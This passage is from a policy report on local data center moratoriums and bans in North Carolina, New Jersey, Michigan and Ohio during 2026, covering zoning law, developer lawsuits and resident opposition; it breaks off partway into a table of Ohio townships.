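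Charlotte's city council voted unanimously on June 8 for a 150-day moratorium, ending November 5. Council member Victoria Watlington said it would give people time to "align on the facts" before deciding on policy (WFAE, *Charlotte City Council approves 150-day data center moratorium*, 2026). It may have been the first citywide halt to any kind of development in Charlotte's modern history. *Data center pause highlights growth debate* (Fahey, 2026) reports that council member Renee Johnson said she had called a moratorium "the 'm word'" a year earlier. Some people in real estate thought the council was turning against growth in general, but Liz Morrell, a policy researcher at the Charlotte Urban Institute, thought the vote had more to do with data centers themselves.

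### What Charlotte's pause stopped

The moratorium covers new applications for "telecommunications and data storage facilities", the term in Charlotte's zoning code. Staff proposed exempting computer rooms that serve a business, hospital or government office on the same site. The city's June 1 list shows that state law exempted the largest projects.

| Project | Data center size | Expected power | Status |
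|---|---|---|---|
| PowerHouse, University City | 1.25 million square feet | 300–500 MW | Exempt, rezoning approved in 2023 |
| Digital Realty, near the airport | 2.34 million square feet | 400 MW | Exempt, rezoning approved in 2025 |
| Digital Uptown | 165,000 square feet | 12 MW | Exempt, by-right project in permitting |
| American Tower, Hood Road | Up to 40,000 square feet | 3 MW | Paused |

The moratorium therefore held up less than half of one percent of the power capacity on the list. The two exempt campuses would each be larger than any data center now operating in North Carolina. The list omits developers who would have applied during the pause, so it understates the effect. But the moratorium changed very little for residents worried about the projects they already knew of.

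### The task force and the November deadline

Charlotte planned to spend 75 days on research and another 75 on new rules. It created a task force of about 20 people, with one member chosen by each council member and the rest by staff, and scheduled meetings from mid-August to late September. Experts would brief the task force on nine parts of data center policy, and it would then make recommendations.

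City of Charlotte's *Data Centers Update* (2026), an August staff presentation, sorted the city's options by what the law allowed. The city could require developers to submit plans for water conservation, energy and noise. It could not remove data centers from zoning districts that already allowed them, or require a particular cooling system, because the state building code governs cooling. Mandatory closed-loop cooling, a common request at the May hearing, would need a change in state law. Staff were still evaluating a new definition of data centers with tougher requirements for the most intensive ones, similar to Moraveck's proposal.

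By September, the rules clearly would not be ready. The city wanted more time to study a report it had commissioned with the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organization, according to WSOC-TV's *Charlotte City Council eyes data center moratorium extension* (2026). A council committee recommended nine more months, and by the public hearing on October 12 the proposal had grown to as many as 11. Turner (2026) reported in *Ahead of data center vote, City Council hears from residents* that residents at the hearing asked for the extension and workers asked the council to let the pause end.

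The pause had been due to end on November 5, but on October 26 the council voted unanimously to extend it to October 18, 2027, at the latest. *Charlotte extends its data center moratorium for 11 months* (Turner, 2026) reports that Owens, who had voted against a hearing in April, said the council had no other option.

Council members said they were mainly waiting for the state. The legislature could change what local governments may regulate, set its own rules for data centers or pass a proposed two-year statewide moratorium, according to WSOC-TV's *Charlotte City Council votes to extend pause on new data center developments* (2026). Waiting is sensible as policy, since the 2024 law blocks the most obvious local remedy, but it is harder to justify under the moratorium statute, which requires new facts for an extension. In June, the city had already cited its limited legal authority and was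 tracking at least nine data center bills. The World Resources Institute's report is a better candidate for a new fact, but according to the city's data center page, the report makes no direct recommendations for changes to Charlotte's rules.

The task force will continue during the extension, and the city plans to hire a consultant to help write policy language. The city had postponed American Tower's hearing until after November 5, and the company may now have to wait until October 2027 for permission to build a 3 MW data center, while the campuses of 300 MW and more go ahead.

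### Other North Carolina pauses

INDY Week reported that Frank Muraca, a policy researcher who tracks the moratoriums, had counted 46 North Carolina local governments with moratoriums by late August. Many were small towns and rural counties, including Boone, Canton and Swain County in the mountains. Charlotte's staff compared 12 of the earlier pauses and found that none of those governments had defined data centers in their codes beforehand, which supports the usual argument for a moratorium, that the rules were not ready.

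Apex, near Raleigh, voted unanimously on April 14 for a twelve-month moratorium. *Apex approves yearlong pause on data-center projects* (Price, 2026) reports that the developer of a proposed 190-acre campus there had withdrawn the month before, so the project's opponents had already prevailed without a moratorium. Orange County also adopted a one-year pause in April, and Harnett County did so in May. Cary adopted an 18-month pause in late August, with a decision on permanent rules due by February 2028. Raleigh later adopted a shorter pause of six months, which ends on April 6, 2027. Chatham County's one-year pause, adopted in February, has led to a lawsuit.

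Sanford and Lee County decided that a moratorium would create a "legal quagmire" and updated their development rules instead. *Davidson County adopts stricter data center rules, rejects moratorium* (Laissle, 2026) reports that the county's commissioners made the same choice in October after hours of debate. Changing the rules directly avoids the statute's tests for a moratorium, but the down-zoning law still limits what the new rules can take away from landowners.

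On April 27, Fayetteville council member Shaun McMillan wanted the city to start preparing a moratorium, and Mayor Mitch Colvin called for a discussion based on facts rather than "talking points", according to CityView (2026). The council put off the decision and voted to gather information for four more months. The news site Cardinal & Pine criticized the delay and noted that the commissioners of surrounding Cumberland County had already scheduled a hearing on a county moratorium. At a heated public forum on June 1, one person was escorted out, and Colvin explained that the 120-day "pause" applied to the council's discussion of a hearing (Cardinal & Pine's *Fayetteville forum on data center moratorium gets heated* (2026)). Developers could still apply to build data centers during the pause.

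## New Jersey: towns that banned data centers outright

Between April 22 and May 28, 2026, the New Jersey municipalities of Monroe, Millville and Andover banned data centers indefinitely, while councils in many other states adopted pauses. By early December, more than 120 towns in the state had bans, according to *NJ mayor called data center bans 'irresponsible'* (Hayes, 2026). That is about a fifth of New Jersey's 564 municipalities.

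### The state's limits on moratoriums

New Jersey towns can rarely adopt a moratorium. Section 40:55D-90 of the Municipal Land Use Law, which authorizes local zoning, forbids towns to halt development while they prepare a master plan or new development rules, the usual reason for a data center pause. The section, *Moratoriums; interim zoning* (New Jersey Revised Statutes, 2023), allows a moratorium only if a qualified health professional gives a written opinion that "a clear imminent danger to the health of the inhabitants" exists, and limits it to six months.

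From 1975, state law let a town adopt interim zoning for one year, and sometimes two, while it wrote permanent rules. The legislature ended that in 1985, according to a history by the law firm Archer.

Judges have applied the health test strictly. In 1988, after a dry summer, Middletown stopped considering large developments for six months. A county health officer wrote that the local reservoirs held about seven weeks of water. The trial judge, Peskoe, threw out the moratorium in *NJ Shore Builders v. Mayor* (1989) because the evidence pointed to weak pumping and distribution rather than a shortage of water. A council worried about electric bills or cooling-fan noise would find that test even harder to meet.

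Peskoe contrasted this with ordinary zoning, which courts uphold if the council's judgment is "at least debatable". A New Jersey town therefore gets more deference from a judge for a permanent ban than for a six-month pause.

A town can't delay a decision on an application indefinitely either. For a site of more than 10 acres, the planning board has 95 days to decide on a complete site plan, and if it misses the deadline, the plan counts as approved. The New Jersey Senate's *Responsible Data Center Development and Resource Protection Act* (2026), a bill on where data centers may go, reprints this part of the existing law.

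### How a ban by zoning amendment works

A town's governing body bans data centers by amending the zoning code to prohibit them in every zone. It introduces an ordinance and sends it to the planning board (or land use board), which has 35 days to say whether the change fits the town's master plan. The governing body then holds a public hearing and takes a final vote. It can pass a resolution to override an unfavorable finding by the board, according to The Township Journal's *Andover, Hardyston move toward banning data centers*.

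Jersey City (2026) introduced a narrower ordinance in July that would bar data centers as the principal use of industrial property, to save the land for businesses that employ more people.

### Monroe Township, Gloucester County

New Jersey has two Monroe Townships. The one that banned data centers is in Gloucester County, in the south of the state, and the other is in Middlesex County.

In March 2025, Monroe Township in Gloucester County added data centers to the permitted uses for a site on the Black Horse Pike. The developer Hexa Builders later applied to build two warehouses there, totaling about 1.6 million square feet, and the planning board approved them on January 8, 2026. CBS News' *Monroe Township, New Jersey, bans data centers after concern from residents* reported that residents feared Hexa would turn the warehouses into a data center.

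The township first tried to regulate data centers. *New Jersey Data Center Bans Draw a Second Developer Lawsuit* (McKillop, 2026), a law firm's account of the dispute, says the council asked the planning board for standards on noise, emissions, water and other effects. The council listed an ordinance containing those standards for its March 11 meeting, then pulled it from the agenda. *Data Center in Monroe Twp. Shuttered Before Development Starts* (Zaffarese, 2026) reported that more than 100 people packed the building that night.

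Two weeks later the council introduced an ordinance removing data centers from the permitted uses on Hexa's site, and on April 8 it introduced a ban for the whole township. The same day, Hexa applied to convert one of its approved warehouses into a data center. The council adopted both ordinances on April 22. On May 12, the day before they took effect, the planning board held a special meeting and found Hexa's application incomplete. Hexa would have a stronger claim to a review under the old rules if it had a complete application on file before the ban.

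Monroe Township's *Ordinance O:25-2026* (2026) expressly prohibits data centers, and anything "substantially similar", in all zoning districts and redevelopment areas. It allows server rooms that serve another business in the same building, up to 2,000 square feet or 2 percent of the building's floor area, whichever is smaller. A 50,000-square-foot clinic could have a server room of at most 1,000 square feet. The roll-call table in the township's published copy is blank.

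Two clauses go well beyond ordinary zoning. Under the first, earlier approvals give no one a vested right to a data center that was not already lawfully operating. The second makes it a violation even to apply for permission to build one.

The mayor wrote in a South Jersey Media column that data centers were now "permanently banned", though a later council could repeal the ban by the same procedure. Hexa sued on June 5, seeking more than $300 million. Its lawyer, Jim Maley, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that nobody had offered scientific reasons for the ban and that the township was following a trend. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Monroe Township has requested the dismissal of a $300 million lawsuit* (2026), the township moved the case to federal court in July and asked for its dismissal. Hexa wanted it back in state court. Public reporting shows no ruling by early December.

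### Millville

Millville, a city in Cumberland County, had no data center application to decide. A1 Data had been promoting a 66-acre campus on a website that described it as "Engineered for Hyperscale Dominance", but it never submitted a plan to the city, according to WOBM. The campus would have drawn 1.4 gigawatts, more than twice the demand of Project West in Georgia. In neighboring Vineland, a large data center was already nearing completion.

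The city's Board of Commissioners voted for the ban on Tuesday, May 19. *New Jersey City at Center of AI Data Center Boom* (2026) quotes the ordinance as calling data centers "incompatible with the City's land use planning objectives, infrastructure capacity, and community character". Mayor Dan Dixon called the ban proactive.

Carmona (2026), in *Millville bans data centers, killing largest proposed facility in New Jersey history*, credited the vote with ending a 2.6-million-square-foot project, which probably overstates its effect. The ban rules out the campus, but a website is weak evidence that A1 Data had the money, customers or grid connection to build it. Millville's ban is also safer in court because no developer had applied, so none had an approval or pending plan to lose. By August, developers had sued over bans in Monroe, Andover and Montgomery, according to the newsletter News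 From The States, which did not list Millville.

### Andover Township

Andover, in rural Sussex County, gave up an offer that Mayor Tom Walsh said could have paid the town $5 million a year for 30 years in place of property taxes, or $150 million in all. National Land Developers, a Pennsylvania company, was interested in a 97-acre former airport site that had been empty for nearly 13 years. The township had adopted a redevelopment plan that allowed a data center there.

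At a packed Andover Township committee meeting on May 7, a man who had cursed at officials got into a shoving match with two police officers as they led him out, according to New Jersey 101.5's *Andover Township officials now weigh a ban on data centers*. Videos of the meeting spread widely. On May 12, the committee introduced Ordinance 2026-13 to repeal the earlier permissions and ban data centers in all zones. The Township Journal reported that the land use board found the ordinance consistent with the master plan on May 19 and that the committee adopted it unanimously on May 28.

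"All the money in the world isn't worth the divisiveness," Walsh said in Hayes (2026), *Dozens of NJ towns are banning data centers*. He did not claim to have found new evidence about data centers.

National Land Developers sued on July 10, arguing that the township had failed to give proper notice and that the land use board's review was perfunctory and contradicted the board's earlier findings. The township's attorney had said in May that the township planned to adopt the ordinance only 16 days after introducing it, though the board's review usually takes 30 to 45 days.

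The township replied that the company had no standing to sue because it did not own the site and its agreement to buy had lapsed. The owner, BHT Properties of Florida, wrote that it had nothing to do with the lawsuit and planned to build a warehouse the town had already approved, according to Insider NJ's *A Rocky Date with Data in Andover*. The township's standing argument looks strong. State law counts someone with a contract or option to buy land as a developer, but a company whose contract has ended has much less to lose from a zoning change. The court set a hearing on dismissal for October 7, but public reporting does not make the outcome clear.

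If the owner goes ahead with its plan, Andover will get a 650,000-square-foot warehouse with 130 loading bays on the site. Monroe's ban also leaves Hexa's approval for two warehouses in place.

### Why the towns chose bans

Section 40:55D-90 would almost certainly have made a one-year pause like Baltimore's illegal, which is why these towns did not adopt one. The law doesn't explain why they chose a ban over permanent rules, because New Jersey towns can allow data centers under strict standards. Monroe and Andover both worked on such standards before they turned to a ban.

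Monroe's ordinance does not mention the limits on moratoriums, and the mayors of Andover and Millville gave other reasons for their votes. Some campaigners do not seem to consider the statute a barrier. ANJEC's *AI Data Centers*, a guide from an association of local environmental commissions, offers towns a model moratorium as well as model bans.

The most likely explanation is that public anger made officials want to stop data centers quickly, and a ban was the only quick way to do so under state law. In North Carolina or Maryland, a council in Monroe's position could have paused applications while the planning board finished its standards, but in New Jersey a developer could file at any time during those months. An official in Cherry Hill, which passed a ban in July, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that once a developer has applied, "legally it might be too late".

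### Variances and legal attacks

A landowner can still ask the local zoning board for a use variance, permission to use one property in a way the zoning forbids. The applicant normally has to show special reasons for the use, and that it would not substantially harm the public or undermine the zoning plan. The test is easier for an "inherently beneficial use". State law's examples include hospitals, schools and solar facilities, but not data centers. A board would have little reason to grant a variance soon after the council had declared the use harmful. In Monroe the request itself could violate the ordinance, which is one of the ordinance's weaker points.

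A developer can also ask a court to strike down the whole ban. Judges defer to ordinary zoning, so the developer has to show that the town acted arbitrarily, broke the required procedure or exceeded its powers. McKillop notes that the Monroe and Andover complaints both attack the town's decision to drop the reasonable standards it had prepared and impose a total ban after a public outcry. A council may change its mind because voters object, but its record should contain planning reasons. Monroe's ordinance gives some, including noise, building scale and the difficulty of reusing the buildings.

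Hexa's 20 counts also include constitutional claims. Hexa argues that a total ban on buildings that carry electronic communication burdens free speech. Janoski (2026) called this theory novel in *Developer challenges Gloucester County data center ban on free-speech grounds*. The township answers that it is regulating a building, not a speaker or a message, which seems the better argument. The township also has a simpler defense that could defeat seven of the counts. The site is in the Pinelands, a protected region where a local board cannot treat an application as complete without a certificate from the regional commission, and Hexa did not get a new one for the data center.

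The size of Hexa's claim may discourage other towns even if the claim fails. In November Mount Laurel's mayor, Stephen Steglik, called a proposed ban "irresponsible" because it could bring lawsuits, and dismissed other towns' bans as "theater". Hayes found that Steglik and his running mate had received $6,500 from Pennoni Associates, an engineering firm that works on data centers. The donation gives residents reason to be suspicious, but the legal risk he described is real.

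### Kenilworth: a protest after approval

In Kenilworth, a two-square-mile borough in Union County, the protests began after construction had started. CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power for AI, bought part of the former Merck pharmaceutical campus in 2025 to build a $1.8 billion, 400,000-square-foot data center. The planning board approved the site's redevelopment that year. Queally (2026) reports in *'We're going to have major issues'* that the project drew little notice until the spring of 2026.

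Residents brought cowbells and whistles to a meeting in May, Yates (2026) reported in *Community rallies against construction of giant data center in small NJ town*. Several said the borough had never notified them. "I know it might be too late to stop it," Diane Moxley of neighboring Garwood told News 12. Protesters returned on May 19 and again on June 17, when they also opposed an expansion they feared.

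Once the building had its approvals and work was under way, a new zoning ban would have done little to stop it. Opponents turned to nearby towns instead. Brill (2026), in *Angry residents in this NJ town are seeking neighboring data center bans*, reports that by November a group founded by a Kenilworth resident was alerting neighboring towns and winning bans there.

### More bans, and no state siting law

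The number of bans grew quickly over the summer, though the counts conflict. *Jackson Becomes 38th New Jersey Town to Ban Data Centers* (2026), a press release dated August 25 and carried by Insider NJ, puts the total at 38. A week later, climate activists counted 93 towns, according to Hayes's *Nearly 100 NJ towns have banned data centers* (2026). Another 55 towns are unlikely to have acted in a week, so the lists probably used different definitions or missed different towns.

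Governor Mikie Sherrill has resisted a statewide moratorium. In July she signed a law that puts data centers in a separate rate class so that they pay their own energy and grid costs. In August she signed another that requires them to report water and energy use twice a year. *Governor Sherrill Delivers All Four Pillars of Data Center Plan* (2026), from her office, also announced guidance to help towns negotiate benefits from developers. None of these measures regulates where developers may build or limits a town's power to ban data centers.

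The Senate bill, which state senator Troy Singleton introduced on June 4, would address where data centers of 25 MW or more are built. Before applying to a town, a developer would need the State Planning Commission to approve a statement of the project's effects on power, water, noise and taxes. The commission would favor former industrial land and examine proposals more closely in places such as the Pinelands. If it did not decide within 60 days, the statement would count as approved. The bill would not require any town to accept a data center, so the local bans could remain in place. It went to a Senate committee that Singleton chairs, and there is no public sign that it had become law by early December.

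## Michigan: townships divided as Microsoft plans a campus in Lowell

Dozens of Michigan local governments have paused data centers, but a permanent ban risks a lawsuit under the state's zoning law. The situation in New Jersey is nearly the opposite. In May 2026 Michigan townships disagreed about whether even a pause was worthwhile. On May 18 the board of Lowell Charter Township, outside Grand Rapids, voted 5–2 against a six-month moratorium while Microsoft was planning a campus there. A day later Meridian Township, east of Lansing, adopted one, although it had received no data center proposals.

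### What Microsoft proposed

Microsoft wants to build at Covenant Business Park, an undeveloped tract near Interstate 96. The site covers about 237 acres, and local leaders expected an investment of $500 million to $1 billion, according to Hoodline's *Cascade Township Slams Brakes on Microsoft Data Center Push Near Grand Rapids* (2026). The plan calls for five data center buildings, a substation and an employee office building, and construction would take about ten years.

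The campus's power demand is unclear. Baxtel, a trade database, lists an agreement with the utility Consumers Energy for up to 1,000 MW, starting in 2028. The agreement isn't tied to one site and may also cover Microsoft's land in nearby Gaines and Dorr townships.

The park is zoned for light industrial and commercial uses, but Microsoft needs a rezoning and a change to the zoning text that would permit data centers in the light industrial district. The text change would also apply to any other land in that district. The township controls the zoning, while the City of Lowell oversees taxes at the park and shares in the benefits, according to FOX 17's *Public hearing on potential data center in Lowell postponed*.

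That hearing, in December 2025, drew more people than the township hall could hold. Microsoft did not name itself as the company examining the site until a letter dated January 2, in which it said it had asked the seller to pause the rezoning so that it could talk to residents first (Microsoft, 2026). The delay seems to have lost the company some trust. FOX 17 reported that residents at a meeting later that month repeatedly complained about a lack of transparency, and one said they were "already behind the 8 ball on water".

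### What the company offered

At an open house in March, Microsoft (2026) promised to pay electricity rates that cover its costs, replenish more water than it uses, and not ask for lower property taxes. It said its newest data centers use water mainly for drinking, handwashing and restrooms. In Michigan, it appeared to be planning air-cooled chillers, which use no water, and closed loops that carry liquid to each chip.

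Microsoft later wrote some of these promises into its rezoning request as binding commitments. Michigan law lets a landowner offer conditions with a rezoning request, and the conditions bind the owner if the township accepts them. The township can't demand such an offer.

Microsoft's commitment to forgo property tax abatements is the most concrete, though it leaves in place the sales and use tax exemptions that the state gave data centers in 2024. The commitment to pay a fair share for electricity may add less than it seems to, because the terms for large loads already include, according to Baxtel, a 15-year minimum contract and monthly billing at 80 percent of the contracted capacity, which protects other ratepayers if a data center uses less power than planned. The commitment to "water-efficient designs" is vague, and a limit in gallons per day would be much easier to enforce.

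Residents were not persuaded. Hundreds came to a planning commission meeting on June 8 that lasted nearly six and a half hours, including about three hours of public comment. "They want our water, despite what they say," one resident told the commission, according to FOX 17's *No decision reached after lengthy Lowell Township meeting*. Ryan Bennett, business manager for a plumbers' and pipefitters' union, was more favorable, saying that local workers should build the buildings if the community wanted them.

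### Why the board refused a pause

Most people at the May 18 meeting supported the moratorium. The campaign group Residents United for a Healthy Lowell had asked for 12 months in a petition titled *Big Tech Wants Our Community Lowell MI Says No*. Township Clerk Monica Burtt, one of the two members who voted yes, said six months would give the township time to write a zoning ordinance that took account of residents' concerns.

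Trustee Andy Vander Ziel voted against the moratorium. Michigan Public's *Why one Michigan township just rejected data centers* (2026) reports that he told the board he was "not a subject matter expert" and wanted to bring in people who were. That argument supports a pause at least as well as it supports refusing one. A stronger reason to refuse was that Microsoft needed a rezoning to build, so the board could already reject the project or take its time deciding.

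The board set up a committee of two board members, two planning commissioners and at least three private citizens to draft a data center ordinance. It also approved a grant agreement for water and sewer upgrades at the business park over the objections of most speakers, as WGVU's *Tensions boil as West Michigan township rejects pause on Microsoft data center* (2026) reported. Opponents could reasonably see the grant as a sign that the board expected the park to be developed with or without Microsoft.

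Some in the audience shouted for a recall. On June 16 the county elections commission approved the wording of seven recall petitions against Supervisor Jerry Hale and trustees Mark Anderson and William Thompson, according to FOX 17's *Effort to remove Lowell Township officials from office advances* (2026). Organizers hoped to collect enough signatures by July 31 for a November vote, but the recall did not make that ballot.

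Three Lowell residents filed on November 10 to run against sitting township board members in 2027, citing the data center and a lack of transparency (Meyer, 2026, *3 Lowell neighbors file to challenge township board incumbents in 2027 election*). Michigan townships normally elect their boards in presidential election years, so the 2027 contest is probably a recall election.

On November 16 the committee presented a draft ordinance of nearly 30 pages that lists what a developer must do before a data center can go forward (Meyer (2026), in *Lowell Township leaders review proposed ordinance for potential data center developments*). The six-month moratorium that the board rejected in May would have ended at about the same time, so Lowell spent those months much as it would have under a pause. Public reporting shows no decision on Microsoft's rezoning by early December. Without the moratorium,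 residents mainly lacked the assurance that the board would not approve the project before the rules were ready.

Microsoft had already bought land in Dorr Township when the township adopted a moratorium, which the company said it stood "in full support of". Stevens (2026) reports in *Efforts to Recall Dorr Twp. Supervisor Over Microsoft Data Center Stifled* that some residents have tried to recall their supervisor over the 272-acre project, but officials had rejected the petition language twice by late June.

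### Other townships' votes

Lowell's refusal was unusual for the area. Besides Dorr, the townships of Zeeland, Caledonia, Cascade and Solon had adopted moratoriums by early June. Solon's moratorium was close to expiring, and the township's planners were on the fifth draft of their data center rules.

Meridian's trustees gave their moratorium initial approval a week before passing it unanimously on May 19. Supervisor Scott Hendrickson told Michigan Public that he did not think the township was the best place for a data center but wanted rules ready "in the off chance" that someone proposed one. He suggested that data centers should face at least as much scrutiny as projects that need a special use permit. A moratorium is easier to support when no landowner is waiting for a decision, but Howell Township adopted one in November 2025 while a rezoning request for more than 1,000 acres was pending.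 *Data Center Moratorium Enacted In Howell Township* (Mathews, 2025) reports that the board voted unanimously for a six-month moratorium and postponed the rezoning.

Planners in Lenox Township, northeast of Detroit, had drafted rules that would allow large data centers along Interstate 94. At a tense hearing on June 2, residents asked the township to extend its existing moratorium instead. The planning commission voted 4–2 to hold the draft for more review (Hoodline's *Lenox Township Planners Hit Pause on Data Center Power Play* (2026)).

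Alpena Township, in the northeast of the state, also adopted a one-year moratorium in late November, with every member present in favor, according to The Alpena News' *Alpena Township approves one-year data center moratorium* (2026). Officials in Delhi Township, south of Lansing, acted before receiving an application, House (2026) reports in *Michigan township rejects data center pitch before talks even begin*. Within days of hearing that developers were exploring a site, they urged the developers to "cease all efforts", a request that may discourage them but doesn't change the zoning.

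State lawmakers also introduced bills in both chambers for a one-year moratorium across Michigan. The bills were still in committee in June.

### The rule against excluding a land use

Section 207 of the Michigan Zoning Enabling Act limits what townships can do after a moratorium. A zoning ordinance or decision may not totally prohibit a land use if there is a "demonstrated need" for it in the township or the surrounding area, unless the use is unlawful or the township has no appropriate location for it. Lawyers call a violation exclusionary zoning.

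A ban like the one in Monroe Township, New Jersey, would be risky under this rule. But the rule does not require a township to approve any particular project, so a township that allows data centers in one suitable district can refuse to rezone farmland elsewhere. The developer also has to show a need, and a technology company's wish to build may not be enough, especially once nearby townships have approved large campuses. A six-month moratorium would be hard to challenge under the rule because it isn't a total prohibition.

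Townships have taken the rule seriously when drafting their ordinances. In April, planner Zach Michels told Marion Township's planning commission that it had to allow hyperscale data centers in rural residential areas as well as industrial ones, because the township had little industrial land. According to the minutes (Marion Township, 2026), the state might accuse the township of being exclusionary if it left out the rural areas. A lawsuit from a developer is more likely. His reading is also cautious, since the law requires an appropriate location, not a large choice of them.

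Once a township's code allows data centers, state law requires officials to approve a site plan that meets the written standards. This is probably why some planning commissioners in Van Buren Township, near Detroit's airport, said in February that they had no choice but to advance a 280-acre data center (TV20 Detroit, *Data center plan heads to Van Buren Township board despite community opposition*, 2026). In October the commission approved the site plan for a 1,000 MW Google facility, apparently the same project. The vote removed the last major permitting hurdle, according to House's *Township vote paves way for Michigan's second hyperscale data center* (2026).

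Writing zoning rules for data centers can look like inviting them. Elaine Ferris, a city council member in Mason, near Lansing, faced a November recall vote over zoning that she said was meant to protect the city before a developer arrived. "We have zero power to prevent this," she told Bridge Michigan. The news site counted at least 28 officials in eight communities who had faced recall efforts over data centers. In August, Ferris's recall appeared to be the only one to reach the November ballot. A council can refuse a rezoning and set strict standards, so Ferris overstated the point, but she was right that a total ban would be hard to defend.

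### Saline Township's settlement

Michigan officials have most reason to worry about the example of Saline Township, a farming community south of Ann Arbor. The developer Related Digital asked the township to rezone 525 acres of farmland for a data center. The planning commission voted unanimously against the request, and the township board rejected it 4–1 on September 10, 2025 (Sheldon, *Saline Township Board Denies Rezoning Request for Data Center*). Supervisor James Marion said the public clearly didn't support the project (WEMU, *Saline Township rejects data center rezoning*, 2025).

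The developers sued, and the township settled to avoid an expensive court fight. The settlement is a consent judgment, an agreement that a court adopts as its own ruling. It allows the data center regardless of the zoning map and includes conditions meant to address residents' concerns. David Landry, the township's attorney, said no current or future zoning decision could alter the judgment, The Sun Times News reported.

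This also deprived voters of a say. Michigan residents can petition for a referendum on a township's zoning change, and Saline residents wanted one. The board had rezoned the land to industrial on January 14, 2026, under a court order, but two weeks later it reversed itself and kept the agricultural zoning, according to ClickOnDetroit's *Saline Township residents frustrated after zoning vote blocks referendum* (2026). Residents then had no rezoning to overturn, and the project went ahead under the consent judgment. In Augusta Township, where a data center still depended on an ordinary rezoning, about 90 percent of voters rejected the rezoning in August, WEMU's *Augusta Township voters overturn Data Center rezoning* (2026) reported.

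Developers broke ground in Saline around the start of June on a campus for OpenAI and Oracle. Bridge Michigan puts the campus's cost at $7 billion and FOX 17 at $16 billion. Tom Hammond, the township's current supervisor, survived a recall attempt over the settlement. He agreed that residents sometimes overestimate local officials' power to stop data centers.

Because Saline settled, no judge decided whether its refusal was lawful. The case shows that a small township may be unable to afford a legal defense, even a strong one. A moratorium would not have solved this problem, because the board would still have had to decide on the land when the pause ended.

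### Lansing's pause after Deep Green left

In April, the British company Deep Green withdrew its plan for a small data center in downtown Lansing, the state capital, before the dispute was settled or the city adopted a moratorium. The city's planning commission had first opposed the rezoning, then recommended it 5–2 on March 3, according to WKAR's *Lansing Planning Commission recommends approving data center in reversal* (2026). Councilmember Ryan Kost drafted a moratorium, also in April.

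Lansing's council passed the moratorium 7–1 in July, according to Michigan Public's *Lansing passes 6-month data center moratorium*. The pause lasts 182 days, from July 27, 2026, to January 25, 2027, while the city defines data centers and writes rules for them.

Building trades objected more strongly in Lansing than in Lowell. Jason Brown of UA Local 333, a plumbers' and pipefitters' union, said a moratorium made the city seem "unwilling to hear any new ideas" about growth. Kost replied that Lansing was only doing what many nearby places had done. That is a fair answer to the fear that developers would go to neighboring communities, at least while those communities' pauses last, but it does not help union members who need the work.

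Jeremy Garza, the only councilmember to vote no, asked why the city should single out data centers when other companies also cause noise and water problems. Nicole Keway Biber of the environmental group Clean Water Action wanted conditions that included money set aside to dismantle the buildings and an end to nondisclosure agreements. She told the council it would be good if a company lost interest because of them.

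## Ohio: township pauses on large electricity users

Ohio townships began pausing data centers in September 2025, when Jerome Township, northwest of Columbus, adopted one of the state's first moratoriums. By April 2026, *Ohio Moratoria* (2026), the Ohio page of Bommarito's inventory, listed 15 townships among its 35 entries. Most of these measures simply name data centers. In June, Montgomery Township, in rural Ashland County, instead defined the facilities it was pausing partly by how much electricity they would use.

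### Montgomery Township's 25 MW definition

Montgomery Township's *A Resolution Establishing a Temporary Moratorium on the Construction of Data Centers* (2026) proposes a two-year ban to limit "abnormal high-energy-consumption developments". It would cover only sites whose main use is storing, processing and distributing data and whose "aggregate monthly demand or peak load" exceeds 25 MW. Other projects that use a lot of electricity, such as a steel mill drawing 100 MW, could still go ahead.

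The definition adds together buildings on adjoining parcels, so a developer can't avoid it by dividing a campus into smaller buildings, the loophole that worried a watershed group in Durham County. It also counts power from any source, so a campus can't stay below the limit by generating some of its own electricity. The wording is weaker on later expansion. Baltimore's moratorium covers any data center capable of using 10 MW, but a developer in Montgomery could argue that a first building drawing 20 MW is below the limit, even if the campus grows later.

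Trustee John Keim drafted the resolution with Michael Donatini, an assistant county prosecutor, Ashland Source reported. Keim had proposed a permanent ban on June 3 and still preferred one, but trustee Josh Boley wanted a temporary measure until the board knew more. The three trustees approved the moratorium unanimously two weeks later, although no project was pending. Keim had visited New Albany, which is near Columbus and has about 40 data centers. Residents there told him they felt "taken advantage of".

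The vote may not have stopped anything immediately, because the resolution first sends the prohibition to the township's zoning commission as a proposed amendment. A hearing follows 20 to 40 days later, and the amendment then goes back to the trustees. The township was also updating its zoning code to confine data centers to industrial and highway commercial districts. Keim said the moratorium would override that part of the code for two years.

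### The petition for a statewide limit

Montgomery's definition probably comes from a petition to amend the Ohio constitution, which has the same 25 MW limit and the same unusual combination of peak load and a monthly figure. Residents of Adams and Brown counties, in southern Ohio, launched the petition to ban construction of larger data centers statewide. The utility AEP Ohio's special contract terms for data centers also start at 25 MW, according to OSU Farm Office, a legal information service at Ohio State University.

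The Ohio Ballot Board voted unanimously on April 2 to treat the amendment as a single measure. Splitting it would have at least doubled the signatures needed. According to WYSU's *A proposed big data center ban in Ohio clears hurdle* (2026), the volunteers still had to collect more than 413,000 valid signatures from at least half of Ohio's 88 counties by July 1, which works out to about 4,600 a day.

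Richland Source's *Richland County commissioners oppose data center plan but cannot ban them* (2026) reported that the campaign had 1,000 signatures in Richland County by May 11. The county has about 1 percent of Ohio's population, so this was roughly half its proportional share of what the campaign needed by then.

There is no sign that the amendment reached the November ballot, though Wilmington, Trenton and other Ohio towns held local votes that month. Townships were still debating their own bans and pauses in late November, a debate that would have been much less urgent if voters had just approved a statewide ban.

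### How the wording spread

Other Ohio governments copied a different text, the April 20 ordinance of Ravenna, a city east of Akron. It names data centers, server farms and cryptocurrency mining facilities separately, which closes the "server farm" loophole that Bommarito found in many moratoriums. Council member Carmen Laudato wanted to ensure that a data center could not "sneak in as something else". Development Docket (2026), an Ohio news site, advised officials elsewhere to get the text from Ravenna's clerk before drafting their own.

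Near Toledo, Providence Township reused the language of Waterville Township's moratorium and planned to follow the zoning advice of Waterville's study committee. In northeastern Ohio, townships in Trumbull County could draw on their county planning commission, which was working on zoning text for data centers when Braceville's trustees adopted a six-month pause on June 2. Braceville's chairman, Todd Garland, doubted the common complaint about noise, saying data centers "can't be any louder" than the Ohio Turnpike, according to the Tribune Chronicle's *Braceville enacts 6-month moratorium on data centers* (2026).

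Sharing text saves small townships legal work. It also means that a successful lawsuit against one township could expose the others.

### The projects behind the pauses

Some townships were responding to a particular developer, and others had only heard what was happening nearby.

| Township | First vote in 2026 | Length | Project or rumor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pierce, near Cincinnati | February 11 | Eight months, later extended to May 31, 2027 | None at first |
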